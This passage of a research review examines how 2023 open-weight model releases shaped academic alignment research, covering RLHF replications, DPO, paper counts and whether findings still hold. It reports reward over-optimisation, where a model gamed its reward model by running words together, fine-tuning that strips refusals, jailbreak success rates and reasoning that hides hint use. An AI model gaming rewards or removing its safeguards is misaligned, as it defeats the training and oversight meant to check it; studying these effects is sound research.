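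The simulation was better for choosing a method than for building an assistant. After PPO training on the simulated feedback, people preferred the model's answers only 43% of the time, no better than before PPO. Using feedback from a single GPT-4 annotator, without the added inconsistency, raised this to 50%.

### Making PPO stable

Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance concentrated on the training algorithm, PPO. They trained an English reward model from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 160,000 of Anthropic's public comparisons, and hired annotators to label 39,000 pairs of answers in Chinese. Then they tried the many small variations of PPO that other papers had recommended.

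The most important choice was to limit how far the model could move from its starting point. A penalty like the one in Meta's reward formula kept training stable for much longer, although Anthropic had found that such a penalty made little difference. Supervised fine-tuning was essential, because PPO damaged the model's language ability when the group applied it directly to a base model.

On English prompts that tested harmlessness, people preferred the RLHF model's answer 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time. The advantage was smaller on helpfulness, at 44% to 30%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the English model lost to ChatGPT on 24% of the harmlessness prompts, down from 45% before RLHF. After RLHF, the Chinese model did worse on exam questions, but mixing ordinary text into PPO recovered some of the lost performance.

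The group published its code and reward models for others to study.

### Separating helpfulness from harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University looked for a way to make an assistant safer without making it refuse everything. In *Safe RLHF*, they had crowdworkers rank the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. This made the task clearer, and the crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

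The group trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings, then used PPO to maximise

reward − λ × cost.

Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.5, the harmful answer scores 2 and the refusal 0.5. With λ at 2, the harmful answer scores −1 and the refusal 2. Training raises λ while the average cost is above a limit and lowers it once the cost falls below it, so that the model doesn't become needlessly cautious. The researchers also tried seven fixed values of λ, and none balanced the two goals as well.

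The researchers started from a reproduction of Alpaca and ran three rounds of training, adding new attack prompts before the second and third. Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the starting model's answers harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. People also found the final model more helpful, by an Elo margin equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca. However, the researchers wrote or selected the test prompts themselves, and some came from the same rounds of attacks as the training prompts, so the low rate of harmful answers may not hold for other kinds of attack.

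The Peking group released its data and code, and others built on them. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the reward and cost models to train assistants with a different algorithm and to evaluate them. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that process images and reports gains of about 34% in both safety and helpfulness.

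### Repeating OpenAI's own experiment

These projects built new assistants, so nobody could check their results against a company's. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) instead repeated OpenAI's 2020 study of summarising Reddit posts. OpenAI had published the human comparisons of summaries from that study, and short summaries are easier to judge than an assistant's answers.

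The group, from Hugging Face, two academic institutions in Montreal and a Chinese company's laboratory, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They list more than 20 important details, many of them easy to overlook. For example, programs often use the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space. Training ignores the filler, so it also ignores the end marker, and the model never learns to stop.

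In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the largest model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger models also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, and summary quality improved with model size, as OpenAI had reported. This is the clearest evidence that outsiders could reproduce RLHF, although it came four years after OpenAI's work and covered one narrow task.

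### Preference training without PPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model directly on comparisons between responses, without training a separate reward model or generating new responses. It minimises −log σ(β[log(p_c/q_c) − log(p_r/q_r)]), where p and q are a response's probabilities under the model being trained and the original model, and c and r mark the chosen and rejected responses.

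DPO needs only two models in memory, which take 126 GB at 7 billion parameters each, half as much as PPO needs. Hugging Face used DPO to train Zephyr from Mistral 7B, and the Allen Institute for AI used it to train Tülu 2 from Llama 2, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Both projects relied on GPT-4's comparisons of other models' answers. Huang and colleagues cite them as successful uses of DPO on larger models.

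It is less clear whether DPO learns the same thing as PPO. In AlpacaFarm's simulation, models trained with each method won 46.8% of comparisons with text-davinci-003. But Huang and colleagues found that DPO was worse than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data at predicting which summary people preferred, at every model size and with every random seed they tested. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still describes PPO as an important baseline for open projects, but lists the computing power it needs among its main limitations.

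### When higher scores mean worse answers

A reward model only approximates what people want. Training against it usually improves the answers at first, but with more training its scores can keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it matters to alignment because it is a small, measurable case of a system pursuing a proxy at the expense of the real goal.

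Several of the replications ran into reward overoptimization. Zheng and colleagues saw reward scores climb steadily without a matching improvement in the quality of the outputs, as judged by people or GPT-4. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with the smallest Pythia model, the reward was higher than in the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries to human ones less than 20% of the time. The model had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Its reward model was also poor, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs.

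Dubois and colleagues found that inconsistent feedback may contribute to models getting worse as training continues. Models trained on human choices, or on simulated choices with random reversals, improved and then got worse. Models trained on the choices of a single GPT-4 annotator did not get worse. A researcher who used only that annotator would have concluded that training could continue much longer than it can with human feedback.

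Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested a remedy in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They adapted an experiment that Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had run on closed models, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement and smaller reward models learn from its choices. AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model was the gold model, and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia wrote the answers. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices to imitate human disagreement.

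"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose all five models give one answer a 2, while four give another answer a 1 and the fifth gives it an 8. The averages are 2 and 2.4, so the average favours the second answer because of one model, which may be faulty. The other two methods favour the first answer. The lowest scores are 2 and 1, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives 2 and −1.52.

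When the program picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, both cautious methods avoided over-optimisation even with the reversed choices, but averaging did not. The ensembles raised the final gold score by up to 70% or 75% over a single reward model. With PPO, the cautious methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model to avoid over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, and the final answers were worse.

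An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share. These five models started from the same Pythia weights and were trained on the same data, so they probably had many mistakes in common. The experiment also treats the gold model's scores as correct. If that model rates long answers higher than people would, an assistant that learns to give needlessly long answers will look like a success.

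### Longer answers

That risk was real, because length affected both the training and the judging. In AlpacaFarm, the average answer grew from 278 characters after supervised fine-tuning to 637 after PPO. (Dubois and colleagues give the second figure in tokens, but they limited answers to 300 tokens, so the unit must be characters.) Both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers, so it is hard to tell how much of PPO's 11-point gain came from better content.

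Length probably also explains why people preferred this small LLaMA model to ChatGPT. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for answers under 1,000 characters. In a related test with a slightly different automatic judge and no such limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, and the PPO model won 44% of its own.

Extra length can add substance. When asked for common causes of stress, the model gave a bare list before PPO and explained each item afterwards. But when Zheng and colleagues examined the pairs on which their Chinese reward model disagreed most with people, they found that it had favoured much longer answers, often with invented facts. In a related failure, their English reward model preferred an answer that confidently described kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, as a porridge over one that asked the user for more information.

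The group also found that over-optimised models wrote longer answers, and suggested monitoring length during training as a warning sign. *A Long Way to Go*, from October 2023, focuses on length in RLHF. Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by capping summaries at 53 tokens, which would be harder with an assistant that has to answer all kinds of questions.

### Generalisation and diversity

RLHF may help a model handle unfamiliar requests while making its answers more alike. Robert Kirk and his colleagues studied the two effects together in 2023. According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), RLHF models generalise well to new prompts but concentrate their probability on fewer answers. The probabilities they assign to their answers can also become a worse guide to how often those answers are right.

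Huang and colleagues' results give some evidence that the reward model, at least, generalises. Their largest one was trained only on summaries of Reddit posts, but it picked the summary people preferred about 69% of the time for both Reddit posts and news articles. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap between performance on training data and on new data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Four times as much data would therefore halve the bound on this gap. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, so we can infer little from it about the errors of a real reward model.

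The loss of diversity follows partly from the objective, which is the score minus β times the distance from the original model. Maximising it exactly would multiply each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescale the results to add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.05, the value Huang and colleagues used, a score difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer about 7 times as likely as the other, and a difference of 0.2 makes it about 55 times as likely. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, but small and perhaps accidental differences in the reward model's scores can still make good answers much less likely.

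Researchers were still working on this in 2026. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) is about models' reduced ability to adopt different perspectives when a prompt calls for them. It cites a paper from the same year by Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues, who describe this kind of reinforcement learning in their title as "Designed to Mode Collapse", meaning that it ends up producing only a few kinds of output.

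### How independent were the replications?

The table shows where each project got its preferences and what it used closed models for.

| Project | Base model | Source of preferences | Use of closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenAssistant Conversations* | Pythia, LLaMA, Falcon | Volunteers | Little in the data |
| Dubois and colleagues | LLaMA | OpenAI's models and crowdworkers | Example answers, preferences and judging |
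| Zheng and colleagues | LLaMA and a Chinese version of it | Anthropic's public data and hired annotators | Judging, alongside people |
| Dai and colleagues | LLaMA | Crowdworkers | Example answers, and judging alongside people |
| Coste and colleagues | Pythia | AlpacaFarm's reward model | Example answers |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia | OpenAI's public data | Judging |
| Zephyr and Tülu 2 | Mistral 7B and Llama 2 | GPT-4 | Preferences |

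OpenAssistant came closest to independence from companies, but its RLHF results were among the least convincing. The Peking group collected its own human preferences, but its starting model had been trained on answers from text-davinci-003. Using data that a company has published is a smaller compromise than relying on a company's closed model, because a university can keep a copy of the data and inspect it.

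Relying on a closed model as the judge is a larger problem when the same model also supplied the preferences. If GPT-4 favours a certain style, an assistant trained on GPT-4's choices will learn that style, and GPT-4 will then rate it highly. Human evaluation can reveal this, as it did when human evaluators found no improvement in a model trained on AlpacaFarm's simulated feedback.

### Which results needed a 2023 model?

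All these projects needed weights to train the language model, because no company then let customers run PPO with their own reward model. Choosing the best of several answers was the only one of their methods that didn't require the weights, since a researcher can score a closed model's output with a reward model on another machine.

The work on over-optimisation didn't need a 2023 model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the same rise and fall with OPT models from 2022, using 1.3 billion parameters for the model under training and 6.7 billion for the gold standard. It also found that a single reward model with three outputs countered over-optimisation about as well as three reward models, while using less compute. The Reddit summaries didn't need Pythia either, since OpenAI had produced good ones in 2020 with a model of 1.3 billion parameters.

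LLaMA made more difference to the work on assistants. Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca because it was small enough for the full procedure, could already hold a basic conversation, and gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. A fine-tuned GPT-J might also have been small enough and given both kinds of answers, but those answers would have been weaker. Zephyr's quality depended on Mistral 7B, but its method would have run on any of the earlier models.

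## Did the 2023 releases cause the research?

Academic research on open-weight models grew quickly after 2023, but so did research on language models of every kind. ChatGPT, which came out three months before LLaMA, and cheaper fine-tuning may also have contributed to the growth. Individual projects can show which experiments needed a 2023 model, but the main evidence for how much less research there would have been without the releases is counts of papers.

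### Counting papers that needed weights

Miller and colleagues, at Georgetown University's research centre CSET, made the most direct count. They chose eight families of open models by downloads and benchmark results, and searched a large database for papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of the families in the title or abstract. For each family they took the 100 most cited papers, or all if there were fewer, and checked whether the researchers had used the model in a way that a closed model's API would not have allowed.

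| Model family | Released | Papers reviewed | Papers that needed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 100 | 49 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 100 | 58 |
| Falcon | 2023 | 100 | 12 |
| Qwen | 2023 | 35 | 11 |
| Mistral | 2023 | 100 | 66 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 2024 | 11 | 6 |
| Phi-3 | 2024 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | | 557 | 258 |

Some papers named several families, so the 557 entries represent 516 different papers, of which 242 needed weights.

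Researchers fine-tuned the model in 67% of the 258 entries, examined its internals in 27%, and compressed it to save memory or computing in 27%. They modified it in some other way in 16%, continued its pre-training in 8%, and combined it with another model in 8%. Three papers measured how models ran on different hardware. The percentages add up to more than 100% because many papers involved more than one of these uses.

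For comparison, the group reviewed about 200 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3. Researchers had used one of these closed models in 129 of them, always only by prompting it. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model, all with versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

The contrast is partly due to which closed models the group chose. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a list of what each company offered outsiders, describes fine-tuning of GPT-4 as experimental and says that Anthropic let almost nobody fine-tune its models. Researchers could therefore do little with either model except prompt it. Miller and colleagues also left out papers that only prompted an open model, so their figures don't show how common such papers were.

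### What the counts can show

The share of papers that needed weights was higher for Llama 2 and Mistral than for GPT-2, but this is weak evidence that the 2023 models changed how researchers worked. With 100 papers per family, the difference between 49 for GPT-2 and 58 for Llama 2 could easily be chance. The difference between GPT-2 and Mistral is less likely to be chance, but many of the papers reviewed only mention a model. GPT-2 may get more of these passing mentions because it is older and famous, which would lower its share.

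*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) lists Falcon, which is also the name of a bird, among the model names that a search program can easily mistake for something else. Falcon's low figure may therefore be a poor measure of the model's use.

The GPT-2 figure is the most informative about cause. About half of the most cited papers on that 2019 model needed its weights, so this kind of research was well established before LLaMA. Interest in the new models grew faster, though. By September 2024, 1,163 papers with at least two citations had named GPT-2 in the title or abstract, about 210 a year since its release. Llama 2 had 522 such papers after 14 months, about 450 a year. But the field was larger by then, so a model as good as Llama 2 would have attracted more papers than GPT-2 anyway.

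Miller and colleagues counted papers from all areas of research and give no separate total for safety. A Singapore group's paper on editing layers of Llama 2 and Mistral to make them resist jailbreaks counts the same as one that trained Llama 2 on medicine. Their search also missed papers that used a model without naming it in the title or abstract. They left out Pythia and the first LLaMA, so they missed most of the research on training checkpoints and on assistants such as Alpaca and Vicuna. They acknowledge that choosing models by popularity and performance excludes those that researchers value for their training data or checkpoints.

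University researchers contributed to 87% of the papers that needed weights, company researchers to 50%, and both to 35%. This is not enough to conclude that universities depended on open models more than companies did, because universities publish more of their research, as Miller and colleagues point out, and there is no matching figure for the papers on closed models.

Even a perfect count of papers would not show whether the 2023 releases caused the research. A paper that needed model weights could not have used GPT-4, but it might have used GPT-J or OPT, which were released before 2023.

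### The claim of 60 safety studies

In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should make AI companies release a small open model alongside each of their largest ones. As evidence that this would help, the four authors, who work at the company Martian, say that more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies have used models derived from LLaMA to develop red-teaming methods (ways of deliberately looking for harmful behaviour), jailbreak defences or interpretability tools.

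The paper gives a count of the studies but doesn't include a list of them, a source for the number, a search method or a cut-off date.

None of its three examples is a clear case of academic safety research that depended on LLaMA. LlamaGuard, a program that classifies harmful text, came from Meta itself. LLAMAFUZZ uses a language model to look for bugs in ordinary software. The third example is sparse autoencoders, which Cunningham and colleagues trained on Pythia rather than LLaMA.

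The figure of sixty studies using LLaMA is plausible for a field of this size. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 438 academic and 255 corporate papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, after dividing the credit for joint papers. But nobody can check the figure of sixty, so it should not be used as evidence about whether the 2023 releases caused the research.

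Upadhyay and colleagues also mention that the LLaMA paper has about 15,800 citations. Citation counts are a poor measure of use, as Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*. They examined 522,248 papers that cite foundation models, which are large pre-trained models for text, images or other data. Over the previous five years, counting citations overstated the number of papers that used a model by 160%. If that average held for LLaMA, about 6,100 of the citing papers would have used it.

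### What each explanation predicts

At least four causes other than the releases could explain the growth in research, and each predicts something different about when the growth happened and which models researchers chose.

| Possible cause | When research should have grown | What researchers should have used |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 open-weight releases | From March 2023, and from July 2023 for research on safety training | The new models, especially for work that needs weights |
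| ChatGPT | From December 2022 | Mainly OpenAI's models |
| New safety funding | Some months or years after the grants | Any model, including GPT-2 |
| Cheaper fine-tuning | From 2021 with LoRA, and again from May 2023 with QLoRA | Any open model, mostly for fine-tuning |
| API access for academics | After each company opened or extended its service | Closed models, for tests of behaviour and simple fine-tuning |

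### ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT explains the overall growth well. Xu, Ding and Bu (2025), in *Open and Closed Large Language Models in Healthcare*, found 6,198 papers posted by June 2024 that named a particular language model in the title or abstract. Of these, 2,982 named only closed models, 2,283 only open ones, and 933 both. Interest in both kinds rose sharply after ChatGPT came out, but interest in closed models rose more. The open releases alone would not explain that difference.

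Researchers' choice of models supports the same conclusion. Dunivin used a program to search the full text of 21 million articles for language models that researchers had used, rather than only mentioned. The search found 157,446 papers that used one between January 2023 and June 2026. Among papers that used a single family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026 as researchers took up other models, many of them newer open ones from China.

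Dunivin treats papers that used several model families as a rough proxy for research on AI itself, rather than research that uses AI as a tool. Llama models appeared in 58.7% of these papers in 2024, but never in more than 12% of single-family papers. Xu and colleagues also found that machine learning papers favoured open models, while papers on computers and society favoured closed ones. ChatGPT may have drawn researchers to language models in general, but those who wanted to study how the models worked still needed the weights.

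The two causes also worked together, since Vicuna required both LLaMA and ChatGPT.

### A test of LLaMA's effect

*Open Sourcing GPTs*, a 2025 paper by Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, comes closest to testing whether the releases caused the research. Habibi compared two groups' weekly contributions on GitHub, such as changes to code and reviews of other people's changes, before and after LLaMA's release. The first group was about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models, excluding Meta's employees. The second was about 4,800 people who worked on popular software unrelated to AI.

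The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Suppose the researchers go from 10 contributions a week to 24, a rise of 140%, while the comparison group goes from 10 to 12, a rise of 20%. The estimated effect is 120 percentage points, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

That is Habibi's main estimate. It was 135% for academics and 89% for people in industry, and other methods and time periods gave overall figures from 40% to 140%. Contributions fell in the first week, perhaps because researchers were trying out the new model, and then climbed for several weeks. They did not jump when OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March, and data ending the day before that release also showed an increase, though a smaller one.

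These percentages make the change sound larger than it was. The effect was about 0.8 extra contributions per researcher per week. Someone who had made very few contributions before LLaMA could double or triple their output with little extra work.

Habibi is cautious about calling the effect causal. The researchers' activity was already rising before the release, the field was unusually busy, and there is no record of who used LLaMA. The sample may also have exaggerated the effect. Habibi identified the researchers from papers collected in January 2024, so they probably include people who moved into the field in 2023 because of ChatGPT. Those people's activity would have risen that spring even if Meta had not released LLaMA, and the comparison group had no such newcomers.

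The study also found that changes to publicly visible code rose significantly among academics but not among people in industry. This is weak evidence that universities gained most, because the industry estimate was also positive and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The study can't separate the effect of Meta's release from that of the leak a week later, and it covers all research on language models. It is moderate evidence that LLaMA increased research activity in general, and only indirect evidence about alignment.

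### Funding, tools and API access

Safety research was growing long before any of these models. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found a significant increase in publications since 2015. Funding may have sustained that growth, and it also supported work on older models, such as the research on facts in GPT-2. But no published study seems to connect safety grants to the papers that followed. Funding could explain why more people worked on alignment in 2023, but it explains less well why so many of them chose Llama 2.

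LoRA and QLoRA reduced the hardware needed for fine-tuning, but they are hard to treat as a separate cause because they are of little use without a model's weights. LoRA could be used with GPT-J in 2021, so if LoRA alone were enough, fine-tuning should have increased well before LLaMA. QLoRA was released between LLaMA and Llama 2, so its effect is nearly impossible to separate from theirs by date. Neither tool would explain an increase in research on activations, which doesn't require training the model.

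Some of these tools came from work on earlier open models. In 2021, Stanford researchers demonstrated prefix-tuning, another form of fine-tuning that takes little computing, on GPT-2. A 2022 method called FlashAttention, which university researchers also tried on GPT-2, cut the memory and computing that models need for long texts. Miller and colleagues found it in at least seven other papers in their sample.

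API access was too limited to explain much of the growth in work on model internals. According to *AI labs can boost external safety research*, OpenAI let a few academics, including Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Kang, fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, and gave a few safety researchers early access to the model. Anthropic gave some researchers $1,000 or more in API credits and gave some Open Philanthropy grantees free access. Google DeepMind offered no fine-tuning of its most advanced models. Such access helps researchers test behaviour and do simple fine-tuning, but it doesn't let them read activations.

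ChatGPT therefore probably did the most to increase the number of papers, while the open-weight releases had more influence on which experiments academics could run. This judgement rests on incomplete evidence, because none of the larger counts covers alignment research alone.

### Evidence that could settle it

A better test would be to count safety papers by month, separating those that needed model weights from those that needed only model-generated text. If ChatGPT was the main cause, both counts should have started to rise at about the same time. If the releases mattered more, the count of papers that needed weights should have risen faster after February 2023, and the count of papers on the internals of refusal should have risen faster after July. Experiment start dates would be more useful than publication dates, which can be many months later.

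Dunivin's method could provide much of this, because its code is public and it can use a paper's full text to distinguish using a model from mentioning it. Researchers could add grant dates to test the role of funding. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) examines how funding affects the choice between open and closed models across science. It sorts papers by whether they only mention a model, use it unchanged or build on it, and the same categories would suit a study of safety grants.

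Meta's approval dates for LLaMA could be the best evidence. Meta approved applications one at a time, so some researchers must have received the weights earlier than others. If those approved first also changed their research first, ChatGPT would be an unlikely explanation, since everyone got access to it on the same day. But the leak would weaken this comparison, because anyone still waiting for approval could download a copy.

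### The limits of university hardware

Even with free weights, academics were limited by their computing power. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) describes an April 2024 survey of academic AI researchers. Most relied on their own institution's graphics cards, and very few rented cloud computing. Between 70% and 80% used their cards for tasks such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones. Only 17% had pre-trained a model, and those models had fewer than 1 billion parameters.

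The paper also gives prices for the most common cards. A 24 GB card, enough to run Mistral 7B, cost $1,300, and an 80 GB card cost $19,000. RLHF with PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model needs at least four 80 GB cards, or $76,000 for the cards alone. Full fine-tuning of the largest Llama 2 model needs at least 14, or $266,000.

Most of the open models that Miller and colleagues studied have between 7 and 70 billion parameters and can run on one graphics card or a few. Researchers rarely continued a model's pre-training, and the group suspects this is because many lack the data and computing power. The same shortage affects alignment research. A university could fine-tune Llama 2 to see whether its refusals survived, but it could not repeat Meta's pre-training with one kind of text removed.

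Scientists as a whole use much smaller models than companies build. Trišović and colleagues estimate that in 2015 the average model scientists used was 5.4 times as large as the average new model. By 2024, the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average one in use, and nearly three quarters of the models scientists used had fewer than 1 billion parameters. The group considers cost and technical difficulty plausible reasons. Many scientists may also not need a large model, since 62% of the use in this study was of models that process images.

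The gap in computing power between universities and companies may be smaller than people assume. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) collected answers from 312 researchers in universities and industry, and found no sign that those in industry had significantly more of it. But "industry" includes many ordinary companies, so an average across all of them is weak evidence about the few that train the largest models. In the same survey, 76% of respondents wanted developers to release smaller versions of their models alongside the large ones, as EleutherAI and Meta did in 2023.

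## Do results from 2023 models still hold?

Most of what academics learned about refusals, truth and steering came from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that answered immediately and only in text. Current assistants often write long chains of reasoning before answering, and many can search the web or run code. A result from 2023 may no longer hold because models are larger, developers train them differently, or people give them different work. Attempts to repeat such results have had mixed success. Fine-tuning still removes refusals, steering works on some newer models and tests but not others, and researchers disagree about whether larger models are safer.

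### How far models have come

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives some of the scores it published in May 2026.

| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Open | 105.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Open | 111.4 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Open | 113.1 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | Closed | 126.0 |
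| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | Open | 142.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 158.2 |

The largest Llama 2 is 13 points behind GPT-4 and 45 behind GPT-5.5. For comparison, 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5.

Small models have improved as well. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) compares the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which solved about 15% of a set of school mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Granite model from May 2026, which solved 93%. Both fit on a 24 GB graphics card, so a laboratory that still uses Llama 2 could run the newer model on the same hardware.

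### Fine-tuning still removes refusals

The 2023 finding that has held up best is that a little fine-tuning undoes safety training. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* tested this again on Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. It estimates how dangerous a model is by multiplying the share of dangerous requests the model complies with by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related knowledge. The safety gap is the difference between this figure with and without the model's safeguards.

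Suppose a large model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly, and removing its safeguards raises its compliance from 5% to 95%. The estimate rises from 0.035 to 0.665, a gap of 0.63. For a small model that answers 35% correctly, the same change in compliance gives a gap of 0.315. In the experiments, the gap widened with model size. The measure probably understates this trend, because a model that guessed every answer would still get 25% right, and guesswork makes up a larger share of a small model's score.

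Data filtering, one proposed defence, has carried over less well. O'Brien and colleagues had protected models of Pythia's design by removing dangerous biology from their training data. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test by Eric Wallace and colleagues in which a version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, and note that developers rarely publish enough of them to compare methods.

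### Steering carries over in part

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, a 2025 study, tested Panickssery and colleagues' steering method on the Llama 3 chat models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Changing the layer and the strength of the vector had the same effects as in earlier models. Vectors built from a single pair of prompts, as in the older method first used on GPT-2, did not work well on the test questions. The larger model was more robust to perturbation, which fits Ali and colleagues' finding that steering weakens with size in Llama 2.

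Steering was less dependable on a problem that hardly arose with Llama 2. A reasoning model may use a hint in a question without mentioning it in its written reasoning, which then poorly reflects how the model reached its answer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether steering makes models acknowledge such hints more often. With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the steering vectors had almost no effect on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With the 12-billion-parameter version, they worked best on MMLU, and with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, they worked consistently only on GPQA.

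Four ways of building the vectors gave similar results, and the dataset on which the researchers applied a vector mattered more than the one they built it from. Anyone who tried only one model on one dataset could have overestimated or underestimated the method.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) identifies two signs that steering will work. The differences in activations between paired examples should point in roughly the same direction, and the activations for the behaviour and its opposite should separate cleanly along that direction. Researchers can check both before steering a new model, which is safer than assuming that it resembles Llama 2. But the evidence for these signs comes from multiple-choice questions and a narrow range of models, so the signs also need testing in other settings.

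### Are larger models safer?

HarmBench found in 2024 that larger models resisted attacks no better than smaller ones from the same family. Two studies from 2026 have conflicting results on whether this is still true.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no general relationship between model size and how often attacks succeeded. Larger Gemma models were safer, but in the gpt-oss, Qwen and Llama families, and among small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, safety got worse with size. Mistral's models were among the most vulnerable, as Mistral 7B Instruct had been in 2023.

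*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reached a different result with 72 models. Among the 46 open-weight models of known size, larger ones tended to commit fewer safety violations. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that every larger model did better than every smaller one. Newer models also tended to commit fewer violations, and this correlation was stronger, at −0.61 across all 72 models.

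The two studies measured different things, since one counted successful attacks and the other counted violations in a single robotics task. Differences between developers can also produce a correlation across many model families. HarmBench's conclusion that training matters more than size still looks sound. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found a large difference in safety between the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-Next, which share a base model. So a result from a chat model may not apply to a reasoning model, even if both were built from the same base model.

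### What replaced the 2023 models

Researchers now have several families to choose from.

| Family | Developer and first release | What it offers researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta, 2024 | Base and chat versions, up to 405 billion parameters |
| Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 | Alibaba, 2024 and 2025 | Many sizes, from about 0.5 to 235 billion parameters |
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | Google, 2024 and 2025 | Ready-made sparse autoencoders |
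| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | Long written reasoning, and smaller models trained to imitate it |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, August 2025 | Reasoning models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, but no base versions |

In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk to safety researchers, Casper (2025) describes R1 as the start of a period in which a powerful new open model has appeared every few weeks. He and O'Brien (2026) credit R1 with making independent safety research possible on models nearly as capable as the best closed ones, whereas Llama 2 was never that capable.

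The newer families also allow wider comparisons. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) covers 23 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, Llama 4 and gpt-oss families. Where possible, it compares a base model, a chat model and a safeguard model, which is fine-tuned only to judge whether text is safe. In 2023, Llama 2 offered only base and chat models in most sizes.

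Safety training has also become less dependent on closed models. Alpaca and Vicuna needed answers from OpenAI's models, but *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained Qwen3 models and models distilled from R1, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on safety examples that the models wrote themselves.

### Who still uses the 2023 models?

There seems to be no count of how many new safety papers use Llama 2, Mistral 7B or Pythia, but figures for science as a whole suggest that their use has passed its peak. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models through papers published up to 2025, including LLaMA, Llama 2 and the largest Pythia. For models released in 2023, use relative to its peak followed the curve

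y = c + 1.38t − 0.45t²,

where t is the number of years since release and c is a constant. The curve is highest at t = 1.38 / (2 × 0.45), or about 1.5 years. For models released in 2019, the peak came after four years. The 2023 estimate is shaky, because it relies on only three years of data and a curve of this kind can pass exactly through any three points.

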